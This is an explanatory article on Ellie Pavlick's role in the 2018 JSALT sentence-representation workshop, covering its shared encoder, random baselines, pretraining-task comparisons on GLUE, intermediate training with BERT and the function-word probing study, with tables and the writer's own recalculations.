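# Ellie Pavlick and the 2018 JSALT workshop on general-purpose sentence representations

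## The workshop, its aim and Pavlick's part in it

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how computers represent the meaning of language. In the summer of 2018, she joined a team at Johns Hopkins University that was trying to build one neural network component to represent the meaning of any English sentence, so that other programs could reuse it for different tasks. The team, led by Sam Bowman of New York University, met for six weeks at the Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop on Speech and Language Technologies (JSALT), which Johns Hopkins runs. Pavlick is an author of all four papers that credit the workshop.

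Bowman's biography in the conference proceedings *Lexical and Computational Semantics* (2019) gives the team's size as twenty-three. In an interview with Potts (2023) in *Podcast episode*, Bowman remembered about a dozen other people in one room of the computer science building. The larger figure may include advisors and consulting participants, whom the team's web page listed under a separate heading.

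On that page, JSALT's *The Sentence Representation Learning Team*, the researchers promised a single shared sentence encoder (the reusable component) and ten "lightweight task-specific attention models" to go on top of it. They also planned new ways of training on unlabeled text and on several tasks at once, and "linguistically sophisticated error analysis". The plan had already shifted by the time they met. As Pavlick told Potts and Alic (2022), in *Podcast episode*, Bowman had pitched the project the previous fall as a search for sentence embeddings, on the model of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. The starting point was Skip-Thought, a method that trains a network to produce the next sentence of a text from the current one. Then ELMo came out, an encoder that gives every word a vector suited to its sentence, and the team rerouted its work around it. BERT, a stronger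 encoder, arrived right at the end. (The team's mascot was Cookie Monster, in honor of ELMo and of the free cookies.)

### From a sentence to an answer

In natural language inference (NLI), a program gets two sentences and has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, "The dog did not chase the duck" contradicts "The dog chased the duck".

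The program first splits the sentence into seven words and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. At this point "duck" has the same vector as it would in "duck behind the wall", because the vector depends only on the word itself. The sentence encoder then takes all seven vectors together and returns seven new ones, each of which also depends on the surrounding words. The new vector for "duck" can therefore encode that this duck is an animal, and the one for "chase" can encode the effect of "not". Finally, a task model uses the vectors for both sentences to compute a score for each of the three answers. In their *GLUE* slides, Bowman, Wang and colleagues drew the same path from text to encoder to task model to output. Their long-term goal was an encoder good enough to improve many different task models and reduce the data they need.

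Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Looking for ELMo's Friends* that training an encoder from scratch is practical only for the few language tasks that have millions of training examples. For other tasks, researchers can pretrain the encoder on a task with plenty of data, then reuse it for the target task. A pretraining task here means a dataset together with a training objective. The most popular objective is language modeling, which means predicting words from the text before or around them and needs no human labels.

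After the move, researchers can freeze the encoder, holding its weights fixed and training only a new task model on its output, or fine-tune it, training the whole network further for the target task. ELMo is a two-layer recurrent network that its makers trained as a language model on mostly newswire text, and people normally used it frozen. BERT, which people normally fine-tuned for each task, is a Transformer, a network that relates all the words of a text to one another through attention. Its makers trained it on books and English Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) examined versions of BERT with 12 and 24 layers.

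The team needed a common test to compare encoders, and Bowman had just finished building one, GLUE, with other colleagues. GLUE consists of nine English tasks. One is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and another is to judge whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. Three involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, and the other four are forms of NLI. The largest of these four, MNLI, has about 393,000 training pairs from several genres. The overall GLUE score is an unweighted average over the nine tasks, so a tiny dataset counts as much as MNLI.

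A GLUE score measures how useful an encoder is, but gives little idea of what information is in its vectors. Probing tests for that information. The researcher freezes the encoder and trains a small model to predict one property from its output, such as whether "duck" is a noun or a verb in the sentence above. If the small model succeeds with the encoder's vector for "duck" and fails with the plain word vector, the encoder has supplied the missing information. A probe with access to the whole sentence might work out the answer by itself, so Tenney and colleagues gave theirs only the vectors for the marked words. Any information about the rest of the sentence then had to come through the encoder.

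### The shared encoder and the random baseline

Two of the workshop's studies used the same encoder design. One was the comparison of pretraining tasks by Bowman and colleagues. The other was *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019), which examined function words (grammatical words such as "not" and "the"). Because the encoder design was fixed, differences in the results could not come from differences in the networks' size or design.

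The bottom layer, taken from ELMo, is a convolutional network that computes a vector for each word from its characters, so even a word absent from the training data gets a usable vector. This layer does not use the neighboring words. A two-layer, 1024-dimensional bidirectional LSTM sits above it. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running vector, with learned gates that control how much old content stays and how much of the new word goes in. "Bidirectional" means one such network runs left to right and another right to left, so each word's output depends on both sides of the sentence.

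That arrangement would not work for language modeling, because a network that has already processed the next word can trivially predict it. So the teams trained separate forward and backward language models and joined their outputs afterwards.

The last piece of the design is a skip connection, a path around the LSTM. For each word *i*, the task model receives both the vector *x*ᵢ from the word layer and the vector *h*ᵢ from the top layer of the LSTM.

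The task model's next steps depend on the task. For MNLI and the other larger sentence-pair tasks in GLUE, it compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, runs a second bidirectional LSTM over the result, and takes the largest value in each dimension to get one vector per sentence, *u* and *v*. A small classifier then predicts the answer from [*u*; *v*; *u*·*v*; *u*−*v*], where the product and difference are taken number by number. This makes the task model rather more complex than "lightweight" suggests. For single-sentence tasks and the smaller pair tasks, the task model has no LSTM of its own.

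Much of the workshop's evidence rests on comparisons with a random baseline. To build it, the team gave the LSTM random weights, froze them without any training, and trained the task models as usual. Whatever a pretrained encoder scores above this baseline is the contribution of pretraining. The random encoder was still useful. Bowman and colleagues report a GLUE score of 67.4 for it, against 58.9 for a bag-of-words encoder, which ignores word order.

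They give the skip connection as one reason the baseline is so strong. The random LSTM scrambles its input, but *x*ᵢ bypasses it and reaches the task model intact, and *x*ᵢ comes from ELMo's pretrained word layer. In the duck example, a task model could learn from the word vectors alone that a "not" in only one of two similar sentences often goes with contradiction. The random LSTM also has some value, because it mixes each word with its neighbors in a fixed, arbitrary way that a trained classifier can use, an effect known from older work on "reservoir computing". A task model that contains its own LSTM can also learn to use context without help from the layers below.

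In some runs the team put all of ELMo, rather than just its word layer, underneath the shared encoder. The skip connection then passed ELMo's contextual vectors directly to the task model, so the "random" baseline in those runs included a fully pretrained language model. An encoder could therefore have learned a good deal and still beaten that baseline only slightly, if ELMo's vectors already gave the task model most of the same information.

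### Pavlick's part

In *Should we care about linguistics?*, a talk given on February 5, a few months before the workshop, Pavlick (2018) discussed the goal the team would pursue. She said deep learning had done so well on translation, question answering and parsing that researchers now wanted to encode "meaning" in a form independent of any application. She argued that the new models raised "age-old" questions. Linguists and cognitive scientists had long proposed competing accounts of how to represent knowledge and draw inferences from it, and people who design neural networks make assumptions about the same issues. She presented experiments with human subjects and language systems to show weaknesses in current models. She also suggested that closer attention to those assumptions would bring better and faster progress, though she called this part speculative.

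The listing for the talk places Pavlick at the University of Pennsylvania. By the time the workshop's papers appeared, she was at Brown, and two of the team's three papers also list her at Google AI Language. She is second of sixteen authors, after Bowman, on the first version of the pretraining comparison. She is last on both probing papers, which have twelve authors for the function-word study and eleven for the study by Tenney and colleagues. Last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, but an author list doesn't reliably show what each person did.

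Bowman told Potts that Pavlick and the linguist Tal Linzen were "co-leading" the workshop team, and that Ian Tenney of Google helped to lead it. Pavlick told Potts and Alic that part of the workshop went into building better encoders, while she and Tenney worked on evaluating them. She credited Tenney as the driving force behind edge probing, a form of probing that asks for the label of a span of words or of the relation between two spans. Bowman similarly recalled that Tenney and his supervisor at Google, Dipanjan Das, had brought the idea to him and Pavlick. He had thought it might be fun science but beside the point. He said Pavlick was "significantly more encouraging". Both interviews rely on memory, four and five years after the workshop, though Bowman, to his credit, gives an account that makes him look less perceptive than Pavlick.

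### The software and the papers

The team wrote its own software for the experiments, a toolkit called jiant. The "j" stands for JSALT, and the other letters don't stand for anything, according to the team's early documentation. A user lists the pretraining tasks and the target tasks in a configuration file. The program trains the shared encoder on the pretraining tasks, loads the best version, freezes it, and trains a separate model for each target task. The team also kept a snapshot of the code from early August 2018, including its bugs, so that others could reproduce the workshop's experiments.

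jiant outlived the summer by about three years. The NYU Machine Learning for Language Lab took over its maintenance, and Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues (2020), in *jiant*, described a version with more than 50 language-understanding tasks, with which they reproduced published results for BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Bowman, Tenney and Alex Wang from the 2018 team are among the authors of that paper; Pavlick is not. In October 2020 Phang and Swanson (2020), in *jiant is an NLP toolkit*, announced a second major version with support for newer Transformer models. Active maintenance ended in October 2021.

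The papers that credit the workshop are these:

- Bowman and colleagues compared pretraining tasks for a shared sentence encoder, as part of the workshop.
- Kim and colleagues tested what encoders learn about function words from different pretraining tasks, in work conducted at the workshop.
- Tenney and colleagues used edge probing to look for grammatical structure in encoders, in work "partly conducted" there.
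- McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether NLI models rely on shallow cues, with funding from the workshop.

The paper by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen is less closely connected to the workshop. They thank members of the sentence representation team for comments and list the 2018 workshop and the US National Science Foundation as sources of support, but they do not describe the research as the team's own. Their test set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", which use the same words but differ in meaning. All four NLI models they trained on MNLI did very badly on it.

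## Which pretraining task makes the best sentence encoder

ELMo's success had made language modeling the obvious way to pretrain a sentence encoder, but it hadn't shown that it was the best. Researchers who pretrained encoders on other tasks had used their own networks, data and tests. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison under common conditions. Language modeling did best by a small margin, and most of the other tasks were hardly better than no pretraining.

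The title adapts the theme song of *Sesame Street*, the children's program featuring Elmo and Bert. ELMo's makers found the name whimsical, and Google's researchers chose BERT to acknowledge ELMo, according to *Inside AI's Muppet Empire*. Getting "past" Sesame Street would mean finding a task that beats language modeling or adds something to it. The paper is the published version of *Looking for ELMo's Friends*, with the same sixteen authors in a different order. Pavlick is now next to last, just before Bowman.

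### The tasks and the three settings

The team used sixteen pretraining tasks. Nine were the GLUE tasks, the smallest of which, WNLI, has 634 training examples and asks what a pronoun refers to. The other seven were:

- Language modeling, once on Wikipedia articles and once on a much larger collection of newswire.
- Translation from English into German, and from English into Russian. A second network has to produce the translation from the encoder's output.
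- SkipThought, the next-sentence task that was the workshop's original starting point, on Wikipedia articles.
- DisSent, which means guessing the connecting word between two clauses. Given "the dog chased the duck" and "the duck got away", the answer might be "but".
- Reddit replies. Bowman and colleagues tried two forms of this task in the first version, picking out the real reply to a comment and writing one. The final paper counts one.

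There were also three mixtures: all the GLUE tasks, all the other tasks, and both groups together. Each training step on a mixture used one task, picked at random with probability proportional to its dataset size raised to the power 0.75. The newswire collection has about 47,000 times as many examples as WNLI, but the exponent made it only about 3,200 times as likely to be picked.

In the first setting, pretraining from scratch, the team trained the shared LSTM encoder on one task or a mixture of tasks, then froze it before moving to the nine GLUE tasks. Only ELMo's word layer was already trained. The other two settings use intermediate training, where an already pretrained encoder is trained on a second task before the target task. With ELMo, the team trained and froze the shared encoder as before, but on top of the full ELMo model. With BERT, they trained BERT itself on the intermediate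 task, then fine-tuned the whole network again for each target task.

The workshop team trained nineteen encoders from scratch, one for each of sixteen pretraining tasks and three task mixtures. They trained seventeen more on top of ELMo and another seventeen on top of BERT, leaving out the two language modeling tasks. With one model for each of nine target tasks, the 53 encoders yielded 477 trained models.

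### What pretraining added

These are the average GLUE scores that Bowman and colleagues reported on the development data for the first two settings. The dataset sizes come from the conference poster by Wang and colleagues.

| Pretraining task | Training examples | From scratch | On ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | 0 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 8,500 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
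| SST (sentiment) | 67,000 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| DisSent | 311,000 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| English–Russian translation | 3.2 million | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| English–German translation | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| SkipThought | 4 million | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Reddit, picking the reply | 18 million | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| Reddit, writing the reply | 18 million | 66.9 | 71.0 |
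| Language modeling, Wikipedia | 4 million | 70.1 | – |
| Language modeling, newswire | 30 million | 70.4 | – |
| All GLUE tasks | – | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| All other tasks | – | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Everything | – | 70.4 | 72.2 |

The team had the resources for only one run of most settings, so some of these gaps are due to chance. To measure this, they repeated three of the experiments five times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the GLUE score was 0.4 for the random encoder, 0.2 for ELMo with MNLI, and 0.5 for BERT without intermediate training. Language modeling's lead of 2.2 points over the random encoder is therefore probably real. MNLI's lead of 0.9 is less certain, and the other single tasks scored within about half a point of the random encoder or below it. Even training the encoder on each target task's own data and then restarting the task model from scratch gave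 a score of only 69.1.

More than two thirds of language modeling's 2.2-point advantage in the average comes from one grammar task, CoLA. The newswire language model scored 30.7 on it and the random encoder 16.9. Divided across nine tasks, that 13.8-point difference adds about 1.5 points to the average (own arithmetic from the published scores), and the other eight tasks together add the remaining 0.7. CoLA's contribution is so large partly because GLUE grades it with a correlation coefficient rather than accuracy, which leaves room for bigger differences. On STS, which measures how similar two sentences are, and on QNLI, a question-answering task recast as inference, the newswire language model did slightly worse than the random encoder.

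WNLI does not affect any of these differences because the team gave every model the same score on it, 56.3%, which is the result of always giving the most common answer. Only one encoder in the first version had reached that score. Some models got 11.3% right, which is worse than chance. This can happen when a model memorizes its training data, because WNLI's development sentences closely resemble training sentences but tend to have the opposite answer.

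Language modeling also had the most data, so its lead could come from the data rather than the task. SkipThought, DisSent and one of the language models were all trained on the same Wikipedia articles, and the language model was ahead of the other two by 1.4 and 1.5 points. In an independent study, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) controlled for data more strictly. They trained copies of ELMo's network on the same annotated corpus, one as a language model and eleven on labels for grammar and meaning, and tested them with linear probes. The language model had the best average score, 66.5, but the best labeled task had 66.1. For a single target task, pretraining on a closely related task usually worked better than language modeling. The standard ELMo, a language model trained on far more text, scored 78.9.

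In that study, an untrained network scored 54.4, about 12 points below the language model. The workshop's random encoder scored much closer to the trained encoders. Liu and colleagues found that the best single layer of their small language model was the word layer, which helps to explain the difference. The workshop's researchers had given every encoder, even the random one, a pretrained word layer, so their comparison leaves out part of what language modeling contributes.

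The average of 70.5 that Bowman and colleagues report for the random encoder on ELMo also doesn't match their nine task scores, which average 72.1 (own arithmetic, with their substitution for WNLI). The same calculation reproduces the averages in the neighboring rows to within a tenth of a point, so either this average or some of the task scores must be wrong. If the task scores are right, the best ELMo encoder, at 72.4, gains 0.3 points from its intermediate training rather than 1.9, and most of the others gain nothing.

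The evidence for mixing tasks is somewhat better. Among encoders trained from scratch, the one pretrained on all the tasks only tied with the one pretrained on newswire language modeling on the development data, but it scored 68.5 to the language model's 66.5 on GLUE's private test data. In discussing this difference, Bowman and colleagues point to tasks such as STS, where the test set includes kinds of text that the training set lacks.

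Another reason not to read much into small gaps is that the team used common values for most training settings instead of tuning them. The main experiment in the first version already took more than 100 days of GPU time, and the team didn't want to favor one pretraining task by tuning on it. But a task that needed, say, a different learning rate would look worse than it is, and the results don't show whether a low-scoring task is useless or just needed different settings.

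### Intermediate training and forgetting

BERT without intermediate training scored 78.8, far above any of the ELMo encoders. It scored 79.6 after intermediate training on MNLI and 73.9 after training on English–German translation. Most intermediate tasks made BERT worse, including most of the GLUE tasks, as Bowman said in a June 2019 talk, *Task-Independent Sentence Understanding Models*. He said MNLI and the GLUE mixture worked best.

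The 0.8-point gain from MNLI is weak evidence by itself, because with a standard deviation of 0.5 per run, two identical setups would typically differ by about that much. (Bowman had better evidence from an earlier study with Jason Phang and Thibault Févry, which reported a 1.5-point gain on GLUE from intermediate training on MNLI and QQP.) The 4.9-point loss after translation is much too large to be due to chance.

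Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. When BERT trains on translation, each update changes those weights to improve the translations, and nothing in the objective protects what BERT learned from predicting hidden words. After 3.4 million sentence pairs, BERT may have lost some of that knowledge, and a small target dataset can't restore it. The ELMo results fit this guess. English–German translation was among the best intermediate tasks for ELMo, which kept its own weights and still passed its vectors to the task model through the skip connection. However, ELMo and BERT differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't settle the question.

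Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) studied the question with BERT's successor RoBERTa in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*. They paired 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks, tuned the learning rate for each task, and ran everything three times. The best intermediate tasks were multiple-choice questions and story completions that require common sense: Cosmos QA raised the average target score by 2.6 points and HellaSwag by 2.0. MNLI raised it by 0.7, close to its gain for BERT. CCG supertagging, which assigns each word a detailed grammatical category, lowered the average by 9.9 points, and QQP lowered it by 7.1. The size of the intermediate dataset made no consistent difference.

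They didn't find a rule that predicts which tasks will help. SocialIQA is also a set of common-sense questions, and Bowman presents it as a success in his talk, with gains of 4 to 8 points on common-sense tasks in another group's work. In this study, it lowered scores by 7.9 points on average. Part of the drop came from runs that collapsed to chance performance, so some of these averages may reflect unstable training more than what the model learns from the tasks.

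They did find better evidence of forgetting. Target scores correlated with the models' ability to detect a swapped word or a reordered sentence, which is close to what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. The correlation came almost entirely from the harmful intermediate tasks, while the helpful ones left the ability roughly intact. This is still a correlation, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues say only that forgetting may explain part of their results.

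### One encoder for every task

If some pretraining tasks produce better general-purpose encoders than others, their ranking should be roughly the same on every target task. Bowman and colleagues checked this by computing, for each pair of target tasks, the correlation between their scores across all the encoders. The correlation was 0.72 for MNLI and sentiment but only 0.03 for CoLA and QNLI. For CoLA and STS it was −0.38, so encoders that were better at judging grammar tended to be slightly worse at judging similarity. CoLA's correlation with the overall GLUE score was 0.95, so a researcher who picked an encoder by its GLUE score would mostly have been picking it for its performance on CoLA.

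The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Scores on QNLI all fell between about 77 and 81, so the order of the encoders there is mostly chance. RTE, another inference task, has only 278 development pairs, which gives each score a sampling error of about three points. SkipThought's whole lead over the random encoder comes from one good result on RTE. The negative correlation between CoLA and STS has a more definite cause. Language modeling helps a great deal on CoLA but not on STS, which is enough to show that the best pretraining depended on the target task, at least among these encoders.

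In the first version, which covered 17 pretraining tasks and 40 encoders but included no experiments with BERT, Bowman and colleagues concluded from this that pretraining an encoder and freezing it "might not be a sound platform for future work". They suspected that the method was already close to the best results it could achieve, and thought that if truly general-purpose encoders were possible, current methods could not produce them. They already had a hint that fine-tuning the whole model for each task would work better. OpenAI's first GPT model, which was fine-tuned this way, scored 72.8 on the GLUE test data, compared with 69.7 for the team's best frozen encoder.

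In the final paper, the worry about random baselines applies specifically to "ELMo's pretrain-then-freeze paradigm". BERT's much higher scores with fine-tuning justify this narrower claim, although BERT also had a different network and more text. But fine-tuning gives up part of the original aim, because each target task ends up with its own altered copy of the encoder and the tasks share only its starting point.

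### The forecast about scaling

In the first version, Bowman and colleagues called further work on language modeling "straightforward and worthwhile", because GLUE scores were still rising at the most text they had tried. They expected more from new methods of pretraining and transfer. In a 2019 talk, Bowman still considered it an open question how far bigger models could take plain pretraining on unlabeled text.

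It took them a very long way, and the forecast about scaling has held up better than the doubts next to it. For encoders, though, there turned out to be a limit. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores on target tasks stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion, which is 300 to 600 times the size of BERT's training text, even though the encoders kept getting better at predicting hidden words. A decoder, a model that predicts each next word from the preceding ones, kept improving on their tests. Their larger finished encoder reaches 91.0 on GLUE, against 85.2 for the larger BERT. (These figures don't compare with the workshop's: the smaller BERT gets 84.7 in their setup and 78.8 in Wang and colleagues'.)

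Researchers still have to choose a pretraining task, but they now choose mostly between kinds of language modeling. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that training an encoder to predict next words and then hidden words works better than training it on hidden words alone. Park and colleagues found that the best share of words to hide depends on what the encoder will be used for. With 6% of words hidden, their small encoder scored 89.5 on GLUE and 43.5 on a document search benchmark; with 50% hidden, it scored 87.5 and 45.0. They nearly matched the better score on each benchmark by mixing the two rates in training, with a separate output layer for each.

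Labeled tasks have also returned to pretraining, now written as text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, always with a language modeling objective. One model had only general text. For the others, a fifth of the mix was questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. The models trained on these questions from the start were ahead after pretraining, and they had a 19% lead on expert-level tests after all the models went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Extra fine-tuning on such questions did not let the plain model catch up. This suggests that it matters when a model is trained on labeled data, and the workshop's experiments with BERT tested only the late stage. The result doesn't show that the workshop's mixtures would have won with more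 computing power, because these models are much larger and have different targets.

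## Do encoders understand function words

Kim and colleagues built nine test sets to find out whether encoders learn how words like "not" and "below" affect a sentence's meaning, and used them to compare pretraining tasks. The corresponding authors are Pavlick and Najoung Kim, then a doctoral student in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins. *Najoung Kim CV* (Kim, 2024) lists a best paper award for the study from the conference \*SEM 2019 and names Bowman and Pavlick as the workshop team's principal investigators.

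Function words are few and very common, and they determine how the content words of a sentence fit together. "The dog is behind the wall" describes a different scene from "the dog is on the wall". "The duck" refers to a duck the reader should already know about, while "a duck" introduces a new one. But encoders might not learn function words well, because standard methods compute a word's vector from the words near it. This works for "duck", which is usually near words like "pond" and "feathers". "Not" and "the" appear near almost anything, so nearby words provide much less information about them.

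### Changing one word

The researchers took real sentences, used rules to alter the function words in some of them, and asked people to judge the results in two formats.

In the acceptability format, a program has to decide whether a sentence is natural. Most of the sentences came from newswire, and the researchers altered half of them, for example by replacing "where" with "who". For the test on sentence boundaries, they took pairs of neighboring sentences from Wikipedia, removed the punctuation and capitals, and moved the boundary by a few words in half the cases.

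The inference format is the NLI task from the workshop's other experiments. The researchers took sentence pairs from MNLI and changed a word in one or both sentences, which can change whether the second follows from the first. In the negation set, each sentence appeared in four forms: unchanged, with "not" added, with a word replaced by its antonym, or with both changes. Combining these forms gave 16 versions of every original pair.

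Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each item. For acceptability, the researchers kept a sentence only if the majority gave the expected answer. For inference, the workers rated on a five-point scale how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. The researchers converted the ratings to the three NLI labels and used the majority label, even if it wasn't the one they expected. They dropped pairs without a majority and pairs that any worker found senseless. This left 3,544 examples in the revised version of the study.

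| Test set | Examples | One altered item | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | 584 | "I talked about who I live" | Unnatural |
| Articles | 508 | "a case is remarkable for a cooperation" | Unnatural |
| Conjunctions | 456 | "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" | Unnatural |
| Sentence boundaries | 478 | "...in a frown the mouth // is slightly parted..." | Unnatural |
| Prepositions | 358 | His head tore free with a jerk. It tore free without a jerk. | Does not follow |
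| Negation | 591 | This is a common problem. This is not an uncommon issue. | Follows |
| Quantifiers | 323 | They are all taken. There are still some left. | Does not follow |
| Spatial words | 157 | Turn left up the alley. Turn right up the alley. | Does not follow |
| Comparatives | 89 | There are more than 300,000. There are less than 300,000. | Does not follow |

(Some of the inference examples are shortened.)

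The researchers released the sets with the Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection, which Pavlick had also helped to build. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues describe the collection in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* as 13 existing datasets on seven kinds of meaning, converted into more than half a million NLI pairs. The datasets now share the same form, so one NLI model can be tested on all of them. The pronoun test also measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the pronoun's gender changes.

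### The encoders and their pretraining

Five of the seven pretraining tasks also appear in the workshop's larger comparison: language modeling on newswire, SkipThought, DisSent, English–German translation, and NLI on MNLI. The other two are CCG supertagging and image-caption matching.

CCG stands for Combinatory Categorial Grammar, a theory in which each word has a category that specifies what the word combines with. In "the dog chased the duck", "the" has the category NP/N, which means it takes a noun (N) on its right and forms a noun phrase (NP). "Chased" has the category (S\NP)/NP. It takes a noun phrase on its right ("the duck"), then one on its left ("the dog"), and forms a sentence (S). Supertagging is the task of predicting each word's category. Once a program has predicted them all, most of the parsing is done. The training data was small, with about 38,000 sentences.

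For image-caption matching, the team used 592,000 pairs of photos and captions. A pretrained image network turned each photo into a vector. The sentence encoder processed the caption, and training pushed its output towards the photo's vector. An encoder trained this way learns only the aspects of language that help match a caption to a photo.

For the acceptability sets, the team put a small classifier on top of each frozen encoder and trained it on about 400 examples from the same test. For the inference sets, they instead used the workshop's much larger NLI task model, which they trained on MNLI and then ran on the altered pairs without further training. They also tested BERT with fine-tuning.

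### What the encoders got right

These are the accuracies in the revised version. The bottom row counts every example equally, so the larger sets have more influence on it.

| Test set | Random encoder | CCG | NLI | Image captions | Language modeling | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Articles | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
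| Conjunctions | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Sentence boundaries | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Negation | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Quantifiers | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Spatial words | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Comparatives | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
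| All examples | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Translation scored 0.58 overall, DisSent 0.57 and SkipThought 0.54. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.47.

The human scores are less informative than they look because they measure how often one annotator agreed with the majority of three, which includes the annotator's own vote. At least two of the three must agree on every item, so the average annotator can't score below 0.67 (own calculation). All three agreed on only 32% of the preposition items, so many of those labels are debatable, and it is unclear how high a perfect program would score.

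Language modeling's lead comes entirely from the four acceptability sets. If each set counts equally, the language model averages 0.68 on them, level with CCG and well above the random encoder's 0.54. On the five inference sets, the language model and the random encoder both average 0.53 (own arithmetic from the published scores). The likely reason is again the large task model, which can perform much of the inference task by itself. The random encoder reached 73.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, and only the encoder pretrained on MNLI did better, with 75.6%. The three encoders that scored below 70% on MNLI (CCG, SkipThought and image captions) also had the three lowest averages on the inference sets. The inference sets therefore largely measure general skill at MNLI.

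That also complicates the finding that Kim and colleagues highlight most, that NLI training helps with negation. The NLI encoder had already trained on MNLI, the source of the altered pairs, and it beat the random encoder on all five inference sets. But extra practice on MNLI doesn't obviously explain why its advantage on negation appeared with an explicit "not" and disappeared with antonyms. On pairs with "not", it scored 0.53, against 0.43 for the random encoder and 0.40 for the language model. On pairs that used antonyms, such as "clean" and "dirty", the NLI and random encoders both scored 0.65. NLI datasets contain many pairs in which a "not" decides the answer, so training on them directly rewards keeping track of it. The NLI encoder also had the best score on conjunctions among the encoders of the shared design. The researchers didn't build that set from MNLI, so the objection doesn't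 apply there.

CCG's best result, on sentence boundaries, is the clearest in the study. It scored 0.82, 11 points above the next best encoder of the shared design. The task suits CCG because an encoder that has learned to predict categories has most of what it needs to detect a wrongly divided pair. For example, if the second half begins "is slightly parted", the category of "is" requires a subject on its left, and there isn't one.

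BERT's scores on the acceptability sets range from 0.97 on conjunctions to 0.52 on articles and 0.50 on wh-words, where guessing would score 0.50. Kim and colleagues treat the low scores as weaknesses in BERT and suggest that its training on pairs of sentences might explain the high ones. The low scores may instead come from a failure to fine-tune all of BERT on only a few hundred examples, since the frozen language model reached 0.67 on wh-words with the same data. The high score on conjunctions may come partly from how the researchers made the set. "And" is much more common in English than "or", so if a program replaces conjunctions at random in half the sentences, "or" becomes a hint that a sentence has been altered. A fine-tuned model could learn that hint without judging whether two clauses contrast.

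The study's most intuitive example is the preposition "below", which can describe a position (boots that end below the knee) or a quantity (a score below sixty). The preposition set has 17 items with the word, 11 spatial and 6 abstract. The image-caption encoder got 7 of the spatial items right and none of the abstract ones, while the NLI encoder got 7 and 3. One abstract item the NLI encoder got right involves people whose incomes do not exceed 125 percent of the poverty level, and the inference that their incomes are below it. Six items are too few to establish that an encoder trained on photos learns the spatial meaning and misses the numerical one, though this would make sense, since photos don't show incomes. If three right answers fell at random among the two encoders' twelve attempts, all three would go to the NLI encoder about one time in eleven (own calculation). The image-caption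 encoder's answers on prepositions did generally differ from those of the other encoders, but it was also the weakest on MNLI, at 62.6%, and a weaker model's answers will often differ from those of better ones.

Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with five different random encoders, and the scores varied by a standard deviation of about one point on average. They also measured how many of each test's words had appeared in each encoder's pretraining data, and found no significant relation to the scores. Repeating the tests with different random encoders doesn't account for the error from the small number of test items. With 89 comparatives, the sampling error of a score near 0.5 is about 5 points (own calculation), so the ranking on that test means very little. Even for the full collection, the sampling error is close to one point. Language modeling's two-point lead over CCG and NLI is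 too small to settle which is best, and the researchers call the three comparable.

### Two versions with different winners

In the abstract printed in the conference proceedings, Kim and colleagues wrote that CCG did best on average, "suggesting that syntactic knowledge helps function word comprehension". In the revised version of August 2019, they wrote that language modeling did best and that CCG and NLI performed comparably. The original figures show where the difference came from. The scores of all the encoders on the four acceptability sets are identical in the two versions, and those on prepositions and negation hardly differ, apart from BERT's on prepositions. The big changes are in the other three inference sets:

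| Test set | Examples | Random encoder | CCG | Language modeling | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 448 → 323 | 0.19 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.78 |
| Spatial words | 180 → 157 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 0.47 → 0.76 |
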